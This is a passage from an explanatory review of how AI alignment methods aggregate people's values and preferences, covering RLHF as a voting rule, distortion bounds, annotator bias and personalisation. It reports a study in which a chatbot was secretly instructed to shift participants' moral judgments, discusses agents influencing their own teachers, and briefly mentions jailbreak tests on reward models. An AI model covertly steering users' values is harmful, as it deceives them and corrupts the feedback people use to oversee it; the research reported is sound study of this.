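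The effect of a given p also varies between datasets. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculated the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the results for p = 1 and infinite p. It was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. They advise decision-makers to plot these distances before choosing p.

The people whose values are being combined could also choose the principle for combining them. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri estimate which principle each participant prefers, combine those preferences into one p, and use it to aggregate the participants' values. Combining the preferences also requires a p, so they try a range of settings and take the result closest to the average.

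The researchers tested the method on data from 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey, using people's views on tradition, having a good time, and an EU-wide benefits scheme. The method gave p = 2.5. They then counted each country as voting for whichever consensus was closest to its own value system. The method's consensus got ten votes, and the consensus at the midpoint described above, p = 2.2, got seven. The midpoint did better in seven of eight further tests that used invented opinions about principles.

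Trevorrow and Ajmeri counted people as egalitarian if they agreed that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. The survey did not ask people how to combine opinions, and somebody can want equal incomes and still think that the majority should decide. The choice of p also made almost no difference to the policy, since on a scale from −1 to 1, support for the benefits scheme was between −0.02 and 0 under every method.

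### Several value systems instead of one

Liscio and colleagues point out that if people fall into distinct groups, a single consensus may represent none of them. The groups can differ over what a value means as well as how important it is. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some Americans associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. If one side's judgment is +1 and the other's is −1, the average is 0, which neither side believes. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest treating public security and personal security as separate values, or grouping people who understand the value similarly.

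*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that groups people automatically. It assigns each person to the value system that best matches their choices, adjusts each value system to fit its members, and repeats both steps. Everyone shares the same matrix, so the groups differ only in their weights. The researchers want value systems that match their members' choices, which they call representativeness, and that differ clearly from each other, which they call conciseness.

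The algorithm was tested on data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each made nine choices between two routes. The model matched 80.7% of choices on average with one value system for everybody, and 84.5% with three.

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
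| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The single value system had put nearly all its weight on comfort, which left out the priorities of about 126 people. The groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers. The time group had more than twice the usual share of business travellers, and the cost group had nearly twice the usual share of people on shopping trips, although the algorithm had no data on trip purpose.

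Still, an improvement of four percentage points is modest. The algorithm always formed as many groups as it was allowed to, so the researchers had to choose the number themselves, and they chose three. Comfort may also look more important than it was, because in 28% of comparisons the model could fit its definition of comfort to the choices. These choices show what people wanted for themselves, so the method still needs testing on ethical preferences, where people may disagree more about what each value means.

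People may also object to being grouped with others who are too different from them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a software agent negotiates for each person, with a limit on how far its value system can be from a partner's. The agent repeatedly moves its value system a little towards those of agents within the limit, but is also pulled back towards the person's original value system, most strongly on the values that matter most to that person. It cuts its link to any agent beyond the limit. Agents still linked at the end form a group with a shared value system.

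The number of groups depended heavily on the limit, which the researchers set by looking at how far apart people were in the data:

| Limit | Groups among 876 Dutch residents | Groups among 36 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

At the strictest limit, the Dutch residents formed one large group and many tiny ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the version with eight groups. One of these ranked becoming an energy supplier for the whole country first among the six policies and another ranked it last, a conflict that a single consensus would have hidden.

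People were generally closer to their group's value system than to a single consensus, but the same would be true of almost any division into groups of similar people. Nobody asked the residents how far they would compromise, and everyone got the same limit. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say the limits implement minimal decision divergence, but the limits restrict changes in weights and matrices, not in decisions. In the earlier example, lowering Mira's weight on benefit from 0.55 to 0.45 would change her choice from X to Y.

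### An agent with several value systems

Several value systems are most useful when each person can have a different outcome. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that learns a separate policy for each group and can follow the one that best fits a given person. People compare whole courses of action, including some produced by the agent's current policies, so that its estimates are accurate for the situations it will create.

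In one test, 15 simulated firefighters had five ways among them of weighing professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The agent sorted them into four or five groups and matched 96.8% of their preferences. In another, 28 simulated users of a self-driving car had 14 ways among them of weighing speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The agent sorted them into four to six groups and matched 90.8% of their preferences. Real people would probably be harder to match, because the simulated people all used weighted sums of the values and agreed on what each value meant, as the method assumes.

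A route planner can follow a different policy for each traveller, and a personalised language model can answer each user differently. But a fire crew or a kidney programme needs one policy for everyone. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention, as an alternative, a single policy that takes all the groups into account. The designer then still has to combine value systems, but only a few.

If the three groups of train travellers had to choose one shared policy by a vote weighted by group size, the comfort group would always win. A lottery with the same weights would choose the comfort group's policy about 68% of the time, the time group's 23% and the cost group's 10%. The lottery is fairer over many decisions, but that may not help a patient who gets only one chance at a kidney. Giving each group one vote would give the 38 people in the cost group as much power as the 262 in the comfort group,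 and a designer could double a group's influence by splitting it in two.

A more cautious agent could act only when the same option is best under every group's value system, and leave other decisions to a committee. The more the groups differed, the more decisions the committee would have to make. Among the train travellers, even the two most similar value systems favoured different options in 43% of choices.

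## What happens when a language model is trained on many people's pooled choices?

The food-rescue system kept a separate model of each participant, but developers of language models usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single scoring function to them. This settles disagreements between people without anyone choosing a voting rule.

### From comparisons to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

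1. People known as annotators see a prompt and two possible answers, and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives every answer a score, by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the pooled comparisons.
3. They train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

If the last step works perfectly, the new probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

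(old probability of y) × e^(t · r(y))

Here r(y) is the score, and *t* measures how hard the developers optimise. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.07 higher, it becomes twice as likely as the other when *t* is 10, and 33 times as likely when *t* is 50. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects on behaviour.

Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the two methods are equivalent in the setting it studies, so its results apply to both.

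### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose 100 annotators judge three answers to the question of who should get a kidney. One answer recommends patient A, one B and one C. The annotators split like the 100 people in the earlier voting example: 65 prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

Halpern and colleagues explain which scores come out instead. They assume that developers know the percentage for every pair of answers, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each answer any score. Write P(y over z) for the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*, and σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Fitting the model means finding the scores that minimise

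L = −Σ P(y over z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

with the sum running over all pairs, in both orders. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves L the same. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of P(y over z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda count of *y*, which is how often annotators prefer *y* to another answer, averaged over all the answers. (A comparison of *y* with itself counts as a tie.) The right side is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every answer. The reward model therefore ranks the answers exactly as their Borda counts do.

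Ernst Zermelo used this equation in 1929 to rank players in tournaments. It also produced Nora's scores from her 30 circular answers.

In the example, B has the highest average at 55%, followed by A at 52.5% and C at 42.5%. The fitted scores imply that about 52% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 35% do. A language model optimised hard enough for these scores would nearly always recommend B.

The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues note the standard criticism that this can reward bland answers. Suppose 45 annotators rank a firm yes to a moral question first, 45 rank a firm no first, and both groups rank a noncommittal answer second. Another ten rank the noncommittal answer first and yes second. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the noncommittal answer wins with 110 points, against 100 for yes and 90 for no.

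Many developers also replace the percentages with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A 51% majority then counts as much as unanimity, and A, B and C tie because each beats one of the others.

### Strength of feeling

Neither rule accounts for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to answer Y by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer Y by 10. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, X wins with 60% of the choices. But Y gives annotators 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 more units of utility on average.

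The result changes if people sometimes choose the option they like less, at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Someone who prefers X by 1 unit picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who prefers Y by 10 units almost never picks X. X's share of the choices falls from 60% to about 44% (0.6 × 0.73), and Y wins. The pooled choices now partly reflect how strongly people feel, because people with weaker preferences make more mistakes.

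The pooled choices reflect the strength of people's preferences only slightly, though. If the majority preferred X by 2 units instead of 1, Y would still be better by 2.8 units on average, but X would win with 53% of the choices. The formula levels off, so a preference of 10 units produces almost the same answers as one of 5.

This also requires that slips come from weak preferences. The kidney studies partly support this, since people wavered more over close comparisons. But an annotator who cares deeply and slips because they are in a hurry would look indifferent.

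### Context missing from the data

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the annotators are and what they thought the question meant.

One hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most students gain slightly, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

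Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average utility from pooled comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) found a similar limit with Bradley-Terry noise in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. For any method, the error in estimating average utilities can be arbitrarily large, even with only two annotators and two answers.

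Pooling gives the right ranking if people's departures from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because one answer matters enormously to a few people.

Developers can at least detect that a reward model is missing information about what affected people's choices. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that annotators disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons recorded the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They did not label which was which for the model. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness, and 53%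 when it was trained on both.

Jailbreaks are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When tested on them, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, did so 13% of the time. It was almost as good at recognising helpful answers (66% against 68%).

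Judging answers by their lowest plausible score makes sense when people object to an answer because it is dangerous. On a moral question that divides people, this method would probably favour answers that offend nobody, a weakness the Borda count already has.

### How much can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues use a measure called distortion to describe how much utility a method can lose. Distortion is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the utility that the best policy would give them.

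They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume Bradley-Terry noise, with β again measuring how reliably people follow their preferences. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. For RLHF without the penalty for drifting, they could prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

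| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any method can give | Proven upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as people answer more reliably, because their slips reveal less about how much they care.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Take β = 5 and suppose that 9.2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, but the majority chooses against it slightly more often than not, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.092, against 0.036 for any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the rest.

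The penalty for drifting can make RLHF much worse. If annotators mostly compare answers with one that the language model rarely gives, the scores may be badly wrong for the answers it usually gives. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

These are worst cases, and asking each person for slightly more comparisons would avoid some of them. If each annotator answers one comparison, a 50–50 result could mean that everybody is indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree. Two comparisons each make it possible to detect the camps, because their members' answers are correlated. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons are enough to identify the full mix of views.

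### Rewording an answer can change the winner

The Borda count depends on which answers are in the pool, and language models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the 100 annotators also see reworded copies of some of the kidney recommendations and split evenly between any two versions of the same recommendation. The table shows how often each recommendation wins on average.

| Answers in the pool | A | B | C | Highest score |
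|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version of each | 52.5% | 55.0% | 42.5% | B |
| Two versions of B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 36.7% | A |
| Four versions of A | 51.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% | C |

Any of the three patients can rank first, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Adding a copy of B hurts B's ranking, because each version is now also compared with the other and wins only half the time, while A gains a second opponent that it usually beats.

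Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard RLHF has this weakness and proposed a correction. Their method weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool, so near-duplicates share roughly the weight that one answer would get. In a test with language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the corrected scores much less than the standard ones.

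The correction needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and it assumes that each person finds similar answers about equally good. "Give it to A" and "don't give it to A" differ by one word, so a measure based mostly on wording would treat these opposite recommendations as copies.

### When everyone agrees and still loses

With full data and a fully flexible reward model, an answer that everybody prefers always gets the higher score. Real reward models have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they rely on features that many answers share. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models of this kind that score answers by a weighted sum of features. They proved that the Bradley-Terry method and most similar ways of fitting the weights can give the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. These methods can also fail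 to reproduce the majority's ranking when majority preferences have no cycle.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a one-person example. In a version with numbers, the person gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Person's score | Fitted score |
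|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Suppose the squares of the fitted weights have to add up to 1. K differs greatly from the other two answers, mainly on the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature improves the fit on two of the three comparisons. The best weights are about 1.00 and 0.06, which rank M below L, even though the person prefers M.

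Even if developers don't impose such a limit, disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. When some annotators prefer the lower-scoring answer, a large gap between the two scores fits the pooled choices poorly, so disputed comparisons keep the weights from growing large.

More complex reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. Under certain assumptions, weighted sums do respect unanimity if the differences between the compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. Developers could reduce the risk by choosing comparisons more carefully, but the scores may still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

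None of this shows how often unanimity fails in practice, and thousands of annotators will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. One answer could then be worse than another by every principle and still score higher.

### Training on preferences directly

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. It trains a language model towards a policy that no rival policy would beat on average. Huang and colleagues' method turned Nora's circular preferences into a lottery in the same way. For the 100 annotators, the lottery recommends A half the time, C 30% of the time and B 20% of the time. B, the Borda winner, is the least likely recommendation because it loses heavily to A.

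Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, even with a penalty for drifting. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

Even when people answer without mistakes, the guarantee doesn't protect a minority with strong feelings. If 60% prefer X to Y, the policy always chooses X, however much the other 40% care. When majority preferences are circular, the policy has to be random, so a doctor who asked twice about the same three patients might get two different recommendations. This is a serious drawback in an adviser, but a hospital could accept it as a lottery if it ran the draw only once.

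### Several reward models

Developers can also keep the disagreement by fitting several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a method some of them developed for fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' percentages. In the kidney example, three models would reproduce all the percentages if they ranked the patients A, B, C (weighted 40%); B, C, A (35%); and C, A, B (25%). The system could then show users several answers, look for a statement that scores well under all the models, or pick a model at random each time.

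A set of opposed models can match the percentages in people's choices even if the groups the models represent don't exist. For example, a 50–50 split could come from people who are all unsure, not from two opposing groups.

If developers know something about each user, they can have the model give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as parents and people over 60. The method learns a single policy that takes a user's groups into account, and it gives every group the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. Each group's result is measured against the best single policy for that group.

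The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 with a random pick. A policy trained to please the whole population therefore served some groups worse than chance. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so the improvement might be smaller for groups chosen without that knowledge.

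Full personalisation gives every user their own reward model. Few users provide enough comparisons for this, so developers usually describe each person as a mixture of a few shared patterns and estimate the mixture from a handful of answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that a personalised model may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and cite calls to limit how far it adapts. Personalisation also doesn't help when users must share an outcome, as in a kidney programme.

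### What pooling does to each person

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate who gains and who loses from pooling. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and that annotators compare the same kinds of options the model will later face. They also assume that the model chooses between two options with the probabilities its scores imply, instead of always picking the higher-scoring one.

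They proved that, under these assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and gives the answer that person would pick.

If people answer without mistakes, nobody can gain by lying, since the most they can do is support the option they prefer. Noise in the answers reveals how strongly people feel, but it also lets them gain by answering more decisively than they feel. Optimising hard for the highest score would bring back the Borda count, which people can also manipulate.

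Wojtowicz and colleagues then estimated how much total welfare a lottery loses when everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Pooled RLHF approaches this lottery if people answer without mistakes and each person supplies an equal share of the answers to every question. An average majority margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17.

| Choices about | Welfare lost, compared with the maximum | Average majority margin |
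|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The lottery's losses were smallest where people agreed most. In the kidney data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against a patient but disagreed about how much weight it should have.

Assuming a weighted sum seems to do little harm here. A model that let the effect of each feature rise or level off predicted the kidney choices slightly better (89.1% against 87.8%), but using the weighted sum instead reduced welfare by only about 1%. The bigger concern is that the researchers estimated utilities from how consistently people chose. Someone who wavers appears to care less and so counts for less in the total, even if they waver because they find the choice painful.

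Among 2,387 people who had compared language model answers, some were worse off under pooled RLHF than if the model had picked between the two answers at random. The same was true under the lottery and under the policy with the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore tested policies that maximise total welfare without letting anyone's welfare fall below a set minimum. This amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

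The floor protected everyone, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose, and a few people accounted for most of the loss. Like a high value of p in the method for averaging value systems, a floor gives a lot of influence to whoever is furthest from everyone else. Developers who want a floor also have to record who gave which answers, information that pooled training discards.

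## Whose biases end up in the agent?

Developers who discard the record of who gave which answers also lose a way to find out whose biases their agent has copied. A bias is something that influences a choice but shouldn't, such as a patient's looks. An agent trained on people's choices picks up their biases along with their values, even if it learns from only one person.

### An agent with one teacher

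Victor, a hypothetical surgeon, trains an agent on his own choices between kidney patients. When two patients differ only in weight, he picks the slimmer one 80% of the time. He is just as likely to pick a patient who would gain ten more years of life than an otherwise identical patient. A Bradley-Terry model gives both differences the same score, ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, so obesity lowers a patient's score as much as gaining ten fewer years of life.

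An obese patient who would gain nine years more than a slim one therefore ends up 0.14 points behind. According to the model, Victor would choose the obese patient about 47% of the time, but an agent that always follows the higher score would choose the slim one every time. The agent would also apply his preference for slim patients to cases unlike any he judged, such as a patient whose weight gain is a side effect of medication, for whom he might have made an exception.

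Victor's choices can't show whether he is worried about the risks of surgery or prejudiced. A habit can also look like a value. If the software always puts the patient who has waited longer on the left, and Victor tends to click on the left when he is tired, the model will show a preference for patients who have waited longer. Shuffling the patients' positions prevents this.

Moods are harder to deal with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a model fitted to someone's answers learns an average over the states they were in when they answered. Say Victor favours patients with dependants in 60% of close cases on an ordinary evening, but in only 40% after a bad shift. If a share *q* of his answers come after bad shifts, the model learns

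0.4q + 0.6(1 − q)

If he always answers after bad shifts, it learns 40%, and asking more questions on such evenings only makes the wrong figure look more certain. Spreading the questions over different days would help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on paid annotators, whose shared working conditions could push many of them in the same direction, so that pooling their answers would not remove the error. They present this as a hypothesis and plan how to test it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and less from people who compare a model's answers.

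The patients affected by Victor's moods have no standing, meaning their preferences don't count. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that the values of everyone a system affects should matter, including people who never use it. An agent that allocates kidneys can't reasonably ignore this advice, though a filter on Victor's own phone could.

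### One person in a pool of ten

Adding more teachers doesn't help much if one of them does most of the teaching. In this example, ten people choose between options A and B:

| | Comparisons | Choices of A | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frequent user | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| The other nine together | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All answers pooled | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |

An agent trained on the pooled answers would choose A, although nine of the ten people nearly always choose B. If each person counts equally, and each of the nine picks A 10% of the time, support for A is (100% + 9 × 10%) / 10 = 19%. Designers can count people equally by dividing the weight of each answer by the number of answers that person gave. This adds noise, since someone who answered three questions carelessly counts as much as someone who answered 600, and it gives people a reason to open several accounts.

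According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgments for language models come from a very small pool of annotators, some of whom work for the developer. Volunteers can widen the pool, but their contributions are also unbalanced. In a project with over 13,000 volunteers and 35 languages, half were in English.

Equal weights also offer little protection against people who exaggerate. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove that one dishonest person can make the result of a recent method for maximising group welfare almost arbitrarily bad, even when everyone answers the same number of questions. In their example, a person who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by faking a strong opinion about a feature that nobody cares about.

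If nobody can ever gain by lying to a method, the method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare for *k* people, or a tenth for ten people. This result builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. One compromise is to fit separate weights for each person and take the median of each weight, which a single liar can't move far. This comes close to the best policy when there are many people and many answers, but only if a policy can vary each feature independently. A kidney programme often can't do that, because each patient comes with a fixed combination of features.

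### How averaging treats a minority

Even when everyone answers honestly and counts equally, a minority may get less than its share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the method that Noothigattu and colleagues had proposed for self-driving cars, which averages everyone's weights. They assumed two groups whose members all agree with each other. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree about a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°. The minority wins this share of the disputes:

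(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority loses most heavily when it disagrees most, because opposing weights largely cancel out in the average and what remains favors the majority. Averaging is still better for the minority than a majority vote on each case, which the minority would always lose in this model. Taking the median of each weight is equivalent to a majority vote here. Drawing one person at random and following their weights would let the minority win exactly 30% of disputes, but Feffer and colleagues note that people may not want a stranger's views to settle a very important question.

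The majority can do better still by misreporting its weights. Imagine that 70% of people care only about years of life gained and 30% only about waiting time:

| | Weight on years gained | Weight on waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's true weights | 1 | 0 |
| Minority's true weights | 0 | 1 |
| Average, if both are honest | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Majority's false report | 0.90 | −0.43 |
| Average, after the false report | 0.63 | 0 |

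The majority pretends to dislike long waits, which removes waiting time from the policy and lets the majority win every dispute. The minority can't gain by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there is a stable outcome, where neither group can gain by reporting something else. If the groups are too similar in size or too strongly opposed, no stable outcome exists, and each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's. For a 30% minority, this happens when the groups' preferences are more than about 155° apart.

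Members of a group don't have to conspire, because they all have the same incentive. But they need to know the sizes of the groups and what the average is likely to be, and to be able to report weights directly. A campaign that tells its supporters how to respond to a public consultation might meet these conditions more easily than participants in a study.

### Who answers and what they can choose

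None of these methods can include the preferences of people who weren't asked. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that language models represent some groups much better than others, though the annotators may not be the main reason.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, for example secular or traditional ones. Twenty-one language models answered the same requests. People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the same region as the models'.

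This also distorts new data that developers collect. A grieving person may want an answer that mentions faith, but can't choose one if all the options are secular. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. A more representative group of annotators would not have solved the problem, because they could not choose answers they weren't shown.

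The bias can favour unexpected groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models from 2023 by having them score possible answers to American opinion surveys, then comparing the results with how different groups had answered. The models agreed most with people from the South with less formal education. They varied a lot in how closely they matched the public overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order of agreement across models. Adding instructions to adopt a particular group's views did not reliably correct the bias. The study doesn't show where the bias came from, but it may come from the text that models learn from before they are trained on annotators' choices.

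More recent models show a cultural bias too. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports 840 answers by three models, including GPT-5.4, to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. The models' advice was more individualist than the answers people in those countries had given to the World Values Survey, most of all for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on a traditional stereotype of the country.

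An unrepresentative group of annotators doesn't always give different answers from a representative one. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments, mostly from people in the United States and the United Kingdom, and found similar patterns across the nationalities, ages and genders it covered. This suggests that those traits made little difference within the sample, but it doesn't show how people in Nigeria, for example, would have answered.

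Removing unreliable annotators also changes whose views count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators were careless, the new verdicts are probably better. But some may have been inconsistent because they found the question hard, in which case excluding them favours people with firm opinions.

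### Agents that influence their teachers

An agent that talks to its users may also change the values it is trying to learn. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others with a second chatbot. The first chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale, and for strictness when it was below.

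| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgment | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted for two weeks, while ratings in the neutral condition did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues took this as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them, but the evidence is indirect, since people can notice an argument's purpose without finding it unusually convincing.

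Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people rate the same thing again. The neutral condition is a poor check on this because its average was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out such drift, but an experiment that assigned the direction of the push at random would be more convincing. The neutral chatbot also avoided moral topics, so some of the effect may come from discussing the scenario, whoever the partner is.

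An agent may be able to influence people's choices without arguing. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions, gave them a random assessment of their morality that supposedly came from an AI, and then had them choose between the kidney patients in each of 20 pairs. People told they would care more about life expectancy went on to favour patients with a higher life expectancy.

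This creates a problem for any agent that shows users what it has inferred. Suppose a user gives waiting time 30% of the weight and the agent wrongly estimates 50%. If seeing the estimate moves the user to 35%, the agent will learn 35% in its next round of training. Its predictions will have become more accurate, partly because the user moved toward its estimate. Designers could guard against this by keeping the answers people gave before they saw any prediction, and by regularly comparing users' answers with those of similar people who have never used the agent. They would still have to decide whether a user who changed their mind had learned something or deferred to the agent.

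### What the remedies can fix

Counting each person equally prevents frequent users from dominating, but it doesn't correct for people missing from the sample. Reweighting can correct for groups that are too small. In a hypothetical sample, 80 people live in cities and 20 in the countryside, while the population is evenly split. Each city resident gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each rural resident gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If 70% of the city residents and 30% of the rural residents support a policy, reweighting lowers the estimate of support from 62% to 50%.

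The larger weights make the result noisier. By a standard formula, these 100 people provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted people. Reweighting also assumes that the 20 rural participants resemble the rural people who did not take part, and it cannot represent a group with no members in the pool. Even a minority with its correct share of the pool can lose nearly every dispute, as in Feffer and colleagues' model.

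Another remedy is to hide features that should not matter. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose asking people which features should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In their preliminary surveys, the vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Hiding these features keeps them from directly affecting participants' choices.

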